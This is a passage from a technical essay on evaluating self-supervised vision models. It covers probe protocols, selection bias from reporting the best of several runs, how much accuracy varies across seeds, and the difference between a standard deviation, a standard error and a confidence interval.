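| *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* | Class token | 9 learning rates |
| *Growing to See* | Class token and averaged patch features | 7 learning rates |
| *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* | Class token, with and without averaged patch features | 5 learning rates |

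*MIM-Refiner* (2024) notes that probes on four joined blocks tend to score best in the *DINOv2* search because more features give the classifier more weights. A model evaluated with this search therefore has an advantage over one whose probe uses a single class token.

Feature normalisation can matter even more. It usually means subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Marks and colleagues ran linear probes with and without a normalisation layer, and the order of two well-known self-supervised methods changed:

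| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k linear probe | Without normalisation (%) | With normalisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 66.9 | 68.1 |
| MoCo v2 | 60.0 | 70.4 |

SimCLR leads by 6.9 points in the first column and trails by 2.3 in the second. Part of the explanation is probably the learning rate. In plain gradient descent, one update on an image changes that image's class scores in proportion to

η‖x‖²,

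where η is the learning rate and ‖x‖ the length of the feature vector. Features ten times as large therefore call for a learning rate about a hundred times smaller, and a single unadjusted rate can be badly wrong for one of the models. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* standardises the features precisely to avoid tuning the rate for each model.

Anyone who tunes the rate should check that the best value is not at the edge of the range. In *Leveraging the Third Dimension in Contrastive Learning* (2023), the best rate on a 100-class subset of ImageNet was usually 30, the largest of the four tried, so a larger one might have done better.

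The choice of which layer to probe can also change which model scores higher. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at many places inside 15 vision transformers, using 18 datasets. The best place beat the final output by up to 10 points. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps, DINOv2 led DINOv3 by 70.1% to 67.1% when the probe used the final output. When it used an intermediate step of the last block, DINOv3 led by 72.9% to 72.2%.

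Researchers disagree about whether to tune a probe for each model. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026), a study of video models, holds the probe fixed so that no model benefits from a larger or better-matched classifier. This is a good reason to fix the probe's size and inputs, but a weaker reason to fix the learning rate, because a fixed rate may suit one model's features better than another's. Giving every model the same search over learning rates, on normalised features, addresses both concerns.

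### How far the protocols agree

Marks and colleagues also used their 26 self-supervised models to test whether the four protocols produce the same ranking. They measured each model's ImageNet accuracy with a kNN probe, a linear probe, and fine-tuning on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labels. They then applied the kNN probe, the linear probe and full fine-tuning to eleven other datasets.

To compare two protocols they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Without ties it is

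ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks and n is the number of models.

On ImageNet, the linear and kNN probes had a correlation of 0.99 when the features were normalised. For 26 models, that is roughly equivalent to every model moving one place in the ranking. Full fine-tuning agreed least with the other protocols. Its average correlation with them was 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the linear probe and 0.91 for fine-tuning on 10% of the labels. At a correlation of 0.79, models typically move about five places.

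Two of the older methods in the study, both on ResNet-50, show what such disagreement can look like. These accuracies are without feature normalisation:

| ImageNet-1k protocol | Jigsaw (%) | ClusterFit (%) | ClusterFit's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN probe | 12.0 | 35.0 | +23.0 |
| Linear probe | 28.6 | 48.6 | +20.0 |
| Fine-tuning, 1% of labels | 17.0 | 25.2 | +8.2 |
| Fine-tuning, 10% of labels | 50.9 | 54.3 | +3.4 |
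| Full fine-tuning | 72.2 | 72.0 | −0.2 |

The more the backbone can learn from labels, the less its pretraining matters here. With all the labels, the two methods perform almost equally well. Someone who saw only the last row would think the methods equally good, although one gives far more useful features without further training.

If a ranking depends on the protocol, a claim that one model is better has to name the protocol ("more accurate under a linear probe"). The intended use should decide which result comes first. A kNN or linear probe suits a backbone that will stay frozen, and few-label fine-tuning suits a laboratory with a few hundred labelled images. Researchers who run several protocols should report all the results, since picking the most favourable afterwards is a form of selective reporting.

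Full ImageNet fine-tuning is a poor guide to how models rank on other datasets. The linear probe on ImageNet predicted those rankings best, with an average correlation of 0.85, closely followed by kNN at 0.84. Full ImageNet fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.73 with fine-tuning on datasets with different categories, and 0.61 with fine-tuning on images in a different style, such as sketches. ImageNet fine-tuning with few labels was the best predictor of fine-tuning results on other datasets. Marks and colleagues suggest that this is because the smaller datasets allow fewer training steps, which makes them more like the few-label setting.

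Even a correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence that models with close scores are ranked correctly. The 26 models' kNN accuracies range from about 12% to 76%, so most pairs are easy to put in order. Two models 0.3 points apart can swap places with almost no effect on the correlation.

### A probe result also measures the tuning of the probe

A linear probe's accuracy can depend on how the probe was trained, even though the backbone stays frozen. Berreby, Du and colleagues (2026) provide a good test of this in *CanViT*. They needed linear classifiers for the five smaller DINOv3 backbones, but the developers had released one only for the largest model, so they trained their own on the published weights. They stored the features first so that each trial needed little compute, then searched over the loss function, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, weight decay and initial weights. The developers'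 probes and the new ones both used 512×512 images. The accuracies below are on ImageNet-ReaL, the relabelled validation images.

| DINOv3 backbone | Original probe (%) | Retrained probe (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 87.0 | 87.08 | +0.08 |
| ViT-S+/16 | 88.0 | 88.08 | +0.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3 | 89.54 | +0.24 |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.2 | 90.42 | +0.22 |
| ViT-H+/16 | 90.3 | 90.31 | +0.01 |

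The retrained probes always match or exceed the original figures. Because the original figures are given to only one decimal place, rounding could explain the smallest difference, but only part of the others, including the gains of 0.24 and 0.22 points.

Gains of this size matter in a close comparison. At the Base size, DINOv3's published lead over DINOv2 is only 0.3 points. Comparing Berreby and colleagues' figure for DINOv3 with the old figure for DINOv2 would give a lead of 0.54 points, although neither backbone had changed. A better probe for DINOv2 might well cancel this increase in the lead.

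Berreby and colleagues chose their settings to maximise accuracy on ImageNet-ReaL, which is also the score they report. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing settings that happened to suit those images. The original figures have a similar problem, since Siméoni and colleagues chose their probe settings on the same images with the original labels.

### Why the best of several results is too high

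Selecting results on the same images used to score them is common in this field. *DINOv2* reports the highest validation accuracy in its search, "as is common practice". *Growing to See* tries four values of k and reports the best result for each model. *Leveraging the Third Dimension in Contrastive Learning* keeps the model with the highest validation kNN accuracy, then reports that model's best linear probe.

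The effect is easiest to calculate for repeated runs of one method that differ only by chance. Suppose that their accuracies are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let F(x) be the probability that one run scores at most x. The best of n runs scores at most x only if all n do, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density n f(x) F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where f is the density for a single run, and so

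E[best of n] = ∫ x n f(x) F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx = μ + eₙσ.

The factor eₙ depends only on n. The last column below uses a standard deviation of 0.1 points, roughly what Wightman and colleagues found for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Number of runs | eₙ | Expected excess over the mean, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 |

Real runs fit this well: over Wightman and colleagues' 100 seeds, the best accuracy was 0.26 points above the mean of 79.72%.

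On smaller datasets the excess can be much larger. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, trained a ResNet 74 times on CIFAR-100, and the middle half of the accuracies spanned 0.98 points. If the accuracies are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.73 points, and the best of ten runs would beat the mean by about 1.1 points. The median gap between successive published results on CIFAR-100 was 0.86 points, so a research group could seem to make a typical advance by running an existing method ten times and reporting the best run.

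If both methods get the same number of runs, the best run's excess over the mean partly cancels out of the gap between them. It cancels fully only if their spreads are also equal. If two methods have the same mean but standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 points, the best of ten runs is expected to be 0.15 points above the mean for the first and 0.46 for the second, so the less stable method appears to lead by about 0.3 points.

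The formula does not apply directly to a hyperparameter search, because some settings really are better than others. Also, 52 linear probes on the same features make many of the same mistakes, so the best of them gains less from luck than the best of 52 independent runs would. On 50,000 images, the inflation from such a search is probably small. It becomes more serious when the test set is small or when the choice also includes seeds or checkpoints.

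The meaning of the excess also depends on whether the claim is about a checkpoint or the training method. Part of the excess may reflect a checkpoint that really is better than most, which benefits anyone who downloads it. The rest comes from the particular test images and would disappear on new ones. Both parts are misleading in a claim about the method, because other people who run it will get μ on average.

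### Boo(n), the expected best of n runs

Bajgar and colleagues object to best-run scores because they rise with the number of runs, which papers often leave out, and so reward whoever has the most computing power. They add that such scores are nearly impossible to refute, because a paper that reports its best run claims only that one model once reached a certain score, which worse replications cannot contradict.

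Still, they see one good reason to care about the best run. People who deploy a model often train several, compare them on validation data and keep the best. The mean undersells what such a user will get. Bajgar and colleagues therefore propose reporting Boo(n), the expected test accuracy of the model that wins on validation data out of n. If validation and test accuracies are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

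Boo(n) = μ_test + ρ σ_test eₙ.

The correlation determines how much of the gain from selection carries over to new images. When only the seed varied, Bajgar and colleagues found rank correlations of just 0.10 and 0.18 for their ResNet and reading-comprehension network. With ρ = 0.18, choosing the best of ten raises the expected test accuracy by about 0.28 standard deviations, compared with an apparent 1.54 if the researcher selects and scores on the same images. When they varied the reading model's hyperparameters at random, the rank correlation rose to 0.83. Most of the gain from picking the best validation result therefore seems to come from better settings, and very little from better seeds.

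Boo(n) can also be estimated without assuming a normal distribution. A researcher trains m models, with m at least n and preferably larger, and sorts them from worst to best validation accuracy. The j-th model's test accuracy then gets the weight

(j/m)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/m)ⁿ.

For four runs and n = 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. With invented test accuracies of 79.6%, 79.9%, 79.7% and 80.0%, in the same order, Boo(2) is 79.86%, the mean is 79.80% and the single best run is 80.0%.

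A best-of-n figure is legitimate only if the best model is selected on different images from those used for the final score, both methods use the same n, the paper states n, and users could plausibly train n models themselves. For linear probes, n = 50 is realistic because each one takes so little compute. It usually isn't realistic for pretraining a large backbone, where the mean over a few runs better describes what a user can expect. Boo(n) also assumes independent runs, so it works for random hyperparameter search but not for search programs that use earlier results to pick the next setting.

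### The rule to write down before looking at test results

Making every choice on a separate set of images removes most of the selection problem and takes little extra work. In their video experiments, Siméoni and colleagues train on 90% of the training set, use the other 10% to choose the learning rate and weight decay, and only then evaluate the chosen settings on the validation set. *A generalizable 3D framework and model for self-supervised learning in medical imaging* (2025) adopts the search from *DINOv2* but makes its selection on validation data and reports accuracy on a separate test set.

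On ImageNet-1k, a researcher can set aside 50 training images per class, or 50,000 images in total (3.9% of the training set). *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives some reason to trust such a split. It compared ResNet-50's accuracy on five sets of 50,000 images split off from the training data with its accuracy on the official validation set. All the differences were within the 95% confidence intervals.

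A supervised backbone pretrained on the full ImageNet training set has already learned from the labels of any images later held out from that set for tuning. Its features may separate those images unusually well, so the settings that work best on them may not work best on new images. The tuning images therefore have to be set aside before supervised pretraining. To keep the comparison matched, the self-supervised backbone should also be pretrained without them.

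Choosing a checkpoint also requires a rule. The simplest is to use the last one, which leaves no choice to make. Berreby and colleagues report both the best and the last checkpoint for some of their models, so readers can see the effect of the choice. The two differed by at most 0.11 points in this case, a segmentation task with eight training runs per method.

For a linear-probe comparison, a complete rule might read as follows:

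- **Data:** 50,000 training images, removed before pretraining, serve for tuning only.
- **Probe:** a single linear layer on the normalised class token of the last block, with the same resolution, crop and number of epochs for every model.
- **Search:** the same 15 learning rates for every model, with a wider range for all of them if any winner lies at the edge.
- **Checkpoint:** the last one from each pretraining run.
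- **Seeds:** a fixed list, with every run included in the result.
- **Final score:** one evaluation of each chosen probe on the 50,000 validation images.

Published checkpoints often make the first item impossible, because their developers pretrained on everything and may have made their own choices using the validation set. A second test set then helps to reveal overfitting. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2020) uses ImageNet-V2 for this, because a model that has adapted too closely to the validation images tends to score lower on ImageNet-V2 than other models with the same validation accuracy. ImageNet-ReaL is less useful here because it only relabels the validation images, and a setting that happens to suit those 50,000 images may still suit them with new labels.

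## How much accuracy changes when training is repeated

Two runs with the same code, data and hyperparameters usually end with slightly different accuracies. The random seed determines the initial weights, the data order, the augmentations, which units dropout switches off and, in some self-supervised methods, which image patches are hidden. In fine-tuning or probing, only the new classifier starts from random weights.

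Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same result each time. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results with different models of graphics card and different versions of the PyTorch library. In one of their tasks, outlining objects in photographs, they could not make two runs identical even with every seed fixed.

### Repeating the probe, the fine-tuning or the pretraining

A self-supervised classifier goes through at least two stages of training, each with its own randomness. If the two contributions are roughly independent, the variance of its accuracy (the square of the standard deviation) is

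σ² = σ²_pre + σ²_eval,

where σ_pre comes from pretraining and σ_eval from the probe or fine-tuning. A researcher who runs r probes on one backbone and averages them reduces the variance to σ²_pre + σ²_eval / r. The first term stays the same, and the spread among the r results gives no hint of its size. A paper that reports "three seeds" therefore has to name the stage that it repeated.

Marks and colleagues ran the evaluation three times for each case they checked, without repeating the pretraining. On ImageNet, a linear probe on SimCLR's ResNet-50 gave 66.87%, 66.82% and 66.85%, and fine-tuning DINO's ResNet-50 gave 76.00%, 76.01% and 76.27%. They conclude that a single run of their protocols can be trusted, but note that this does not cover the uncertainty from pretraining. Results varied more on Pascal VOC, a smaller dataset, where fine-tuning a Jigsaw backbone gave 64.62%, 64.73% and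 63.22%. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, fine-tuned three pretrained models on ImageNet with 50 seeds each and found standard deviations of about 0.1 percentage points. Picard warns that these figures understate the variation because all runs of a model started from the same checkpoint.

Few studies have repeated self-supervised pretraining itself, mainly because it takes so much compute. *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Pipelines* (2021) reports that one 200-epoch pretraining run takes more than 500 GPU-hours for MoCo v2 and more than 1,000 for SwAV. It names pretraining as the main source of variance in its results, but checks this only once, with three SwAV runs. Across tasks from classification to depth estimation, results varied on average by less than 0.85% of their mean. The paper calls this negligible, but 0.85% of a 70%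 accuracy is 0.6 points, twice the gap that many rankings depend on.

More recent results show that the variation can differ greatly between methods. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) introduces a method called Bootleg. In Bootleg, a network sees part of an image and predicts the features that several layers of a slowly updated copy of the network compute for the rest. The paper compares Bootleg with MAE, which predicts the missing pixels, and I-JEPA, which predicts only the copy's final features. It uses each method to pretrain a ViT-S on ImageNet-1k for 300 epochs with three seeds. The table compares these results with those of Marks and colleagues.

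| Stage repeated | Method and backbone | Standard deviation on ImageNet-1k (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe only | SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning only | DINO, ResNet-50 | 0.12 |
| Pretraining, then a probe | MAE, ViT-S | 0.2 |
| Pretraining, then a probe | Bootleg, ViT-S | 0.6 |
| Pretraining, then a probe | I-JEPA, ViT-S | 2.9 |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Still, if MAE and I-JEPA had the same true standard deviation and normally distributed accuracies, estimates with a ratio as extreme as 2.9 to 0.2 would occur only about 1% of the time.

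### Supervised training over many seeds

There is much better data on supervised training, because some networks train quickly enough to be run thousands of times. Picard trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, taking 30 seconds to train and test each time. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Another 500 runs, each twice as long, averaged 90.70% with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. In these longer runs, accuracy stopped rising after about 25 epochs and the spread stopped shrinking too, so training even longer would probably not have removed the spread.

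Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet 100 times with their A2 recipe. They used seeds 1 to 100, having used seed 0 for all their other results, and scored the last checkpoint of each run. One run takes 55 hours on four GPUs, so the experiment used about 22,000 GPU-hours.

| Test set | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Seed 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
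| ImageNet-1k validation | 79.72 | 0.10 | 79.50 | 79.98 | 79.85 |
| ImageNet-ReaL | 85.37 | 0.08 | 85.21 | 85.55 | 85.45 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 67.99 | 0.23 | 67.39 | 68.69 | 67.90 |

Seed 0 was 0.13 points above the mean on the validation images and 0.09 below it on ImageNet-V2. The spread also depends on the recipe and the stage of training. Over ten seeds, the standard deviation was 0.14 points for the longer A1 recipe and 0.09 for A2. At epoch 100 of A2's 300 epochs, runs differed by as much as 10 points, but most of that difference disappeared in the last 50 epochs. Comparing two methods halfway through training is therefore much less reliable than comparing them at the end.

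The standard deviation is better than the range for comparing experiments of different sizes, because the expected range grows with the number of runs even when the standard deviation stays the same. The ranges of the two experiments, 1.82 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on ImageNet, therefore exaggerate the difference between them. For k runs with normally distributed accuracies, the expected range is 2eₖσ, where eₖ is the factor for the best of k runs from the previous section. This gives 1.77 points for Picard's 10,000 runs (2 × 3.85 × 0.23) and 0.50 for the 100 ResNet-50s (2 × 2.51 × 0.10), both close to the observed ranges. Picard's best and worst seeds, which he calls "black swans", are about as extreme as a normal distribution would produce in that many runs.

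### Which random choices matter

Bouthillier and colleagues tried to measure how much of the variation came from each source. They used five tasks, including CIFAR-10 with a VGG11 network, and varied one source at a time over 200 runs. To vary the data, they pooled all the images and drew new training and test sets. They also ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of three search methods, using up to 200 trials per search.

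| Source varied | Variance, compared with that from data sampling |
|---|---|
| Data sampling | The largest source |
| Initial weights | Usually less than half |
| Data order | About the same as initial weights |
| Hyperparameter search | On average, about the same as initial weights |

Most of the data-sampling variance in the first row probably comes from drawing new test images, because a calculation based only on the number of test images reproduces the standard deviations fairly well. The row therefore isn't evidence that new training images change the network more than anything else does.

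Bouthillier and colleagues warn that the shares do not add up to the total. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, shows that they can be far from additive. He gave initial weights, data order and augmentation separate seeds and trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs, 4,000 times per condition. Varying all three produced a standard deviation of 0.160 points, and varying only the initial weights produced 0.158. Varying only the data order or only the augmentation gave similar results. Three independent contributions of that size would have combined to give a standard deviation of √3 × 0.158 = 0.27 points.

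Repeated runs give different results because training amplifies tiny differences. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of a run and changed nothing else. After 128 epochs, the altered network and the original disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks trained with different seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models. Across five runs per condition, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

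In a full-length training run, then, varying any one of these sources produces as much spread in accuracy as varying all of them. In short runs, it produces less. After four epochs, Jordan's networks had a standard deviation of 0.45 points when everything varied and 0.38 when only the initial weights did. Giving two methods the same seed probably does little to cancel the noise between them, because any difference between the methods makes the two runs diverge from the first update.

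An unlucky hyperparameter search may settle on a poor learning rate, which lowers the accuracy of every run that uses it. Repeating training with ten seeds and the same hyperparameters cannot show what another search would have found.

### Whether a lucky seed gives a better model

Across Picard's 10,000 training runs on CIFAR-10, two seeds of the same method differed in accuracy by 1.82 points, a gain that would count as a real advance in computer vision. Picard suspects that this variation has led to many overstated results in published papers. Researchers submit more than 10,000 papers a year to the major vision conferences, usually after trying many variants of their model. Even if none of the variants makes a difference, each trial is another draw from the distribution of accuracies, and reviewers favour high scores. Because the spread in accuracy remains stable after training converges,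 Picard also infers that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

Jordan tested whether some runs produce better networks than others. He trained his CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times for 64 epochs each, with a mean accuracy of 94.42% and a standard deviation of 0.149 points. He then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some networks were better, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the single best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. The ResNet-50 result was similar, since the seed that stood out on ImageNet-V2 had an ordinary score on the validation images.

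Picard's claim that some seeds are intrinsically better therefore seems wrong for networks trained to completion. His main worry remains, though, because a lucky seed still raises the reported accuracy, and Jordan's result means almost none of the excess would carry over to new images.

### Separating test-set noise from true differences

Jordan explains the spread by showing that the errors of a fully trained network are nearly independent across images. For example, 36.2% of his 60,000 networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of the networks would have got both right, and 21.83% did. Among the nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

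Each image then acts like a biased coin, tossed once per run. Let pᵢ be the share of runs that classify image i correctly. With n images, the tosses alone give the accuracy a variance of

V_noise = (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The noise comes from images that some runs get right and others get wrong, since all other images add nothing to the sum. On CIFAR-10, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, slightly less than the observed 0.149.

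The small excess makes it possible to estimate how much the networks truly differ. Let cᵢ be 1 if a run classifies image i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Accuracy is the average of the cᵢ, so its variance across runs is

Var(accuracy) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Var(cᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ).

The first part is V_noise. The covariances in the second part tend to be positive if some networks are better all round, because a network that gets one image right is then more likely to get others right. Jordan proves that the average covariance between two randomly drawn images equals the variance of true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of images of the same kind. The second part contains n(n − 1) covariances, which leads to the estimate

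σ²_true = n/(n − 1) × (Var(accuracy) − V_noise).

For CIFAR-10, the difference in variance is 0.149² − 0.145² = 0.0012, which gives a true standard deviation of about 0.034 points (0.033 from the unrounded figures). True differences between networks therefore make up about a twentieth of the observed variance. Jordan also trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet, with a mean accuracy of 71.0%. Their observed standard deviation on the validation images was 0.118 points, and their true standard deviation was 0.034 points.

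Jordan suggests that one run per configuration is enough if all runs yield equally good models. This makes sense for someone who just needs a good network, but anyone comparing two configurations still has to account for the 0.118 points of noise in each run's score.

Other researchers can apply the formula to their own runs if they record which images each run classified correctly. With few runs, they can detect only large effects. A variance estimated from ten runs is typically off by nearly half its value, so ten runs are too few to reliably detect an effect that accounts for one twentieth of the variance.

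For problems with two classes, Jordan can even predict the noise in advance. He relies on a regularity called class-wise calibration: if 30% of the networks trained with one recipe call certain images "cat", about 30% of those images really are cats. Suppose that a share q of the networks assigns an image to the first class. By calibration, the image belongs to that class with probability q, so a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 2q(1 − q). The variance of cᵢ across networks is q(1 − q), exactly half of that. When true differences are negligible, this gives

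Var(accuracy) ≈ error rate / 2n.

For a 5% error rate on 10,000 images, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. It closely matched the observed spread on 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10. For more than two classes, he can prove only a lower limit. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, that limit is 0.008 points, which is too far below the observed 0.118 to be useful.

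Accuracy varies more between training runs when the test set has fewer images, regardless of the number of classes. ImageNet-V2 has a fifth as many images as the validation set, which should multiply the noise by about √5. For the 100 ResNet-50s, the noise was 0.10 points on the validation set, so we would expect 0.10 × √5 = 0.22 points on ImageNet-V2. Wightman and colleagues measured 0.23.

### Settings where 0.1 points is the wrong figure

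A standard deviation of about 0.1 points describes supervised networks trained to the end on ImageNet and tested on 50,000 images of the same kind. Papers should not borrow it for other settings. Jordan's estimates of the true standard deviation already cover a wide range:

| Training and test set | True standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.52 |
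| ImageNet, validation images | 0.034 |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 |
| ImageNet, tested on ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The last three test sets contain different kinds of images from the training set. ObjectNet shows household objects from odd angles and in unusual places, ImageNet-R contains paintings and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. The same 1,000 ResNet-18s that are nearly equal on ordinary photographs differ in their true accuracy on drawings, with a standard deviation of 0.257 points. At that spread, a group of 50 runs will typically include two whose true accuracy differs by more than a point. But a network's accuracy on drawings barely predicts its accuracy on ObjectNet, so no seed is best across all the test sets.

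Fine-tuning on little data can be far less stable. Huang (2026), in *When Does Geometric View Synthesis Help Wine Label Retrieval?*, fine-tuned DINO's ViT-S/16 to recognise 1,000 wine labels from one photograph of each, plus six altered copies. With ordinary augmentation, three runs from the same pretrained checkpoint with different seeds gave accuracies from 38.4% to 49.5% on 4,295 new photographs, with a standard deviation of 5.62 points. Independent errors at this accuracy could account for a standard deviation of at most √(0.44 × 0.56 / 4,295), or about 0.8 points, so nearly all of the spread must come from real differences between the networks.

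The choice of training images made a large difference to this spread. Huang also produced the copies in three other ways that treat the label as part of a cylinder and show it from new angles. The standard deviations were then 0.16, 1.46 and 2.31 points, with the same backbone, fine-tuning recipe and seeds. (Three seeds can agree by luck, so the 0.16 may be too low.)

Accuracy can also be unstable for only one combination of network and dataset. *PatchAdaNet* (2026) presents a method for learning new groups of classes one after another without labels. Over 15 seeds on CIFAR-100, its convolutional version scored from 17.9% to 28.5%, while its transformer version scored from 29.3% to 32.9%. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional version varied much less, from 64.8% to 67.0%.

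When training is unstable, a seed that happens to score well can be worth keeping. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on 3,668 sentence pairs, to judge whether the sentences in each pair mean the same thing. Across runs, the smaller model's accuracy had an observed standard deviation of 0.80 points and a true standard deviation of 0.21. The larger model's were 2.24 and 2.08, so a run of that model that did well on validation data was probably a better model.

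Accuracy can be stable across training runs while other measures vary. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They measured certified robustness, the share of images for which a program can prove that no pixel change below a given size alters the predicted class. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At one size of change, certified robustness had a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

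Le and Cao somewhat exaggerated the contrast by stopping each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which keeps the accuracies close together. The spread in robustness is real, though. They checked 100 images per network, for which independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points. When they split the images in half, the networks' robustness on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.96, the opposite of what Jordan found for accuracy. On a second dataset, photographs of the surface of Mars with and without frost, the standard deviation of robustness reached 11.8 points and the correlation fell as low as 0.31. Le and Cao also list 11 papers that claim improvements in certified robustness of 2.0 to 9.9 points, none with a confidence interval.

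## Reporting a mean with a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval

Researchers who train a model several times usually report the mean followed by "±" and a second number. That number may be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. These measure different things, and one can be several times as large as another for the same runs.

### Three quantities from the same five runs

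Suppose five runs of a method, each with a different seed, reach accuracies of 76.0%, 76.1%, 76.2%, 76.3% and 76.4%. The mean x̄ is 76.20%.

The **standard deviation** of k runs with accuracies x₁ to xₖ is

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (k − 1) ).

Here the squared deviations add up to 0.10, so the standard deviation is s = √(0.10 / 4) = 0.16 points. It is useful to someone who plans to train the model once and wants to know how far the result may lie from the mean. Extra runs make s more accurate but do not shrink it towards zero.

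The **standard error** is

SE = s / √k = 0.158 / √5 = 0.07 points.

The standard error measures how precisely the runs estimate the true mean. If a researcher repeated the five-run experiment many times, the resulting means would typically lie about 0.07 points from the true mean. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error.

The **95% confidence interval** for the mean is

x̄ ± t × SE,

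where t is a multiplier that depends on the number of runs. For five runs it is 2.78, which gives 76.20 ± 0.20, or 76.00% to 76.40%. These are the values of the true mean that the data allow. The 95% describes the procedure, which captures the true mean in 95% of repetitions.

A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty in the estimated mean, not the range of future results. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists as a common error the belief that 95% of future estimates will fall inside the interval. An interval built from five runs contains the next single run only about 68% of the time. A prediction interval, x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k), contains it 95% of the time and is much wider.

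| Printed result (%) | Number after the "±" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 76.20 ± 0.07 | Standard error | How well do we know the mean? |
| 76.20 ± 0.16 | Standard deviation | How far do single runs typically lie from the mean? |
| 76.20 ± 0.20 | Half-width of the 95% confidence interval | Which values of the mean do the data allow? |
| 76.20 ± 0.48 | Half-width of the 95% prediction interval | Where will the next run probably fall? |

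All four rows are correct, although the first looks almost seven times as precise as the last. Readers can convert one quantity into another if they know which one follows the "±" and how many runs there were, but they can't do so from a bare "±".

The standard error is always smaller than the standard deviation, and Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, suspects that many authors choose it to make their data look less variable. Wullschleger, Aghlmandi and colleagues (2014), in *High Incorrect Use of the Standard Error of the Mean*, found that 64% of 441 articles in three cardiovascular journals incorrectly used the standard error at least once to describe the spread of the data.

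The standard deviation has two versions, one that divides the sum of squared deviations by k and one that divides it by k − 1. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, uses k by default, as the University of Edinburgh's course notes *Error bars* point out. The difference is negligible for 100 runs but not for three. DINO's three fine-tuning runs from the previous section (76.00%, 76.01% and 76.27%) have a standard deviation of 0.12 points with k, the figure given there, and 0.15 with k − 1. Dividing by k − 1 is the right choice for estimating how much further runs would vary.

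### What three or five runs can establish

With very many runs, the multiplier t is 1.96. That value is right only if the true standard deviation is known, and a few runs give only a rough estimate of it. Three runs can have similar accuracies by luck, and an interval based on that small spread would be far too narrow. The t distribution corrects for this with a larger multiplier. The correction is exact if the runs are independent and their accuracies are normally distributed. Bouthillier and colleagues found that a normal distribution described the accuracies in their experiments well.

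| Runs | t | Half-width of the 95% interval | True coverage of ±1.96 SE | True coverage of ±1 SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 s | 81% | 58% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 s | 88% | 63% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 s | 92% | 66% |
| Very many | 1.96 | Close to 0 | 95% | 68% |

Using 1.96 for the five runs above would have given ±0.14 instead of ±0.20, and the interval reported as 95% would have been an 88% interval. The table also shows why five runs are worth doing even when three seem enough, because for the same standard deviation, the two extra runs halve the width of the interval.

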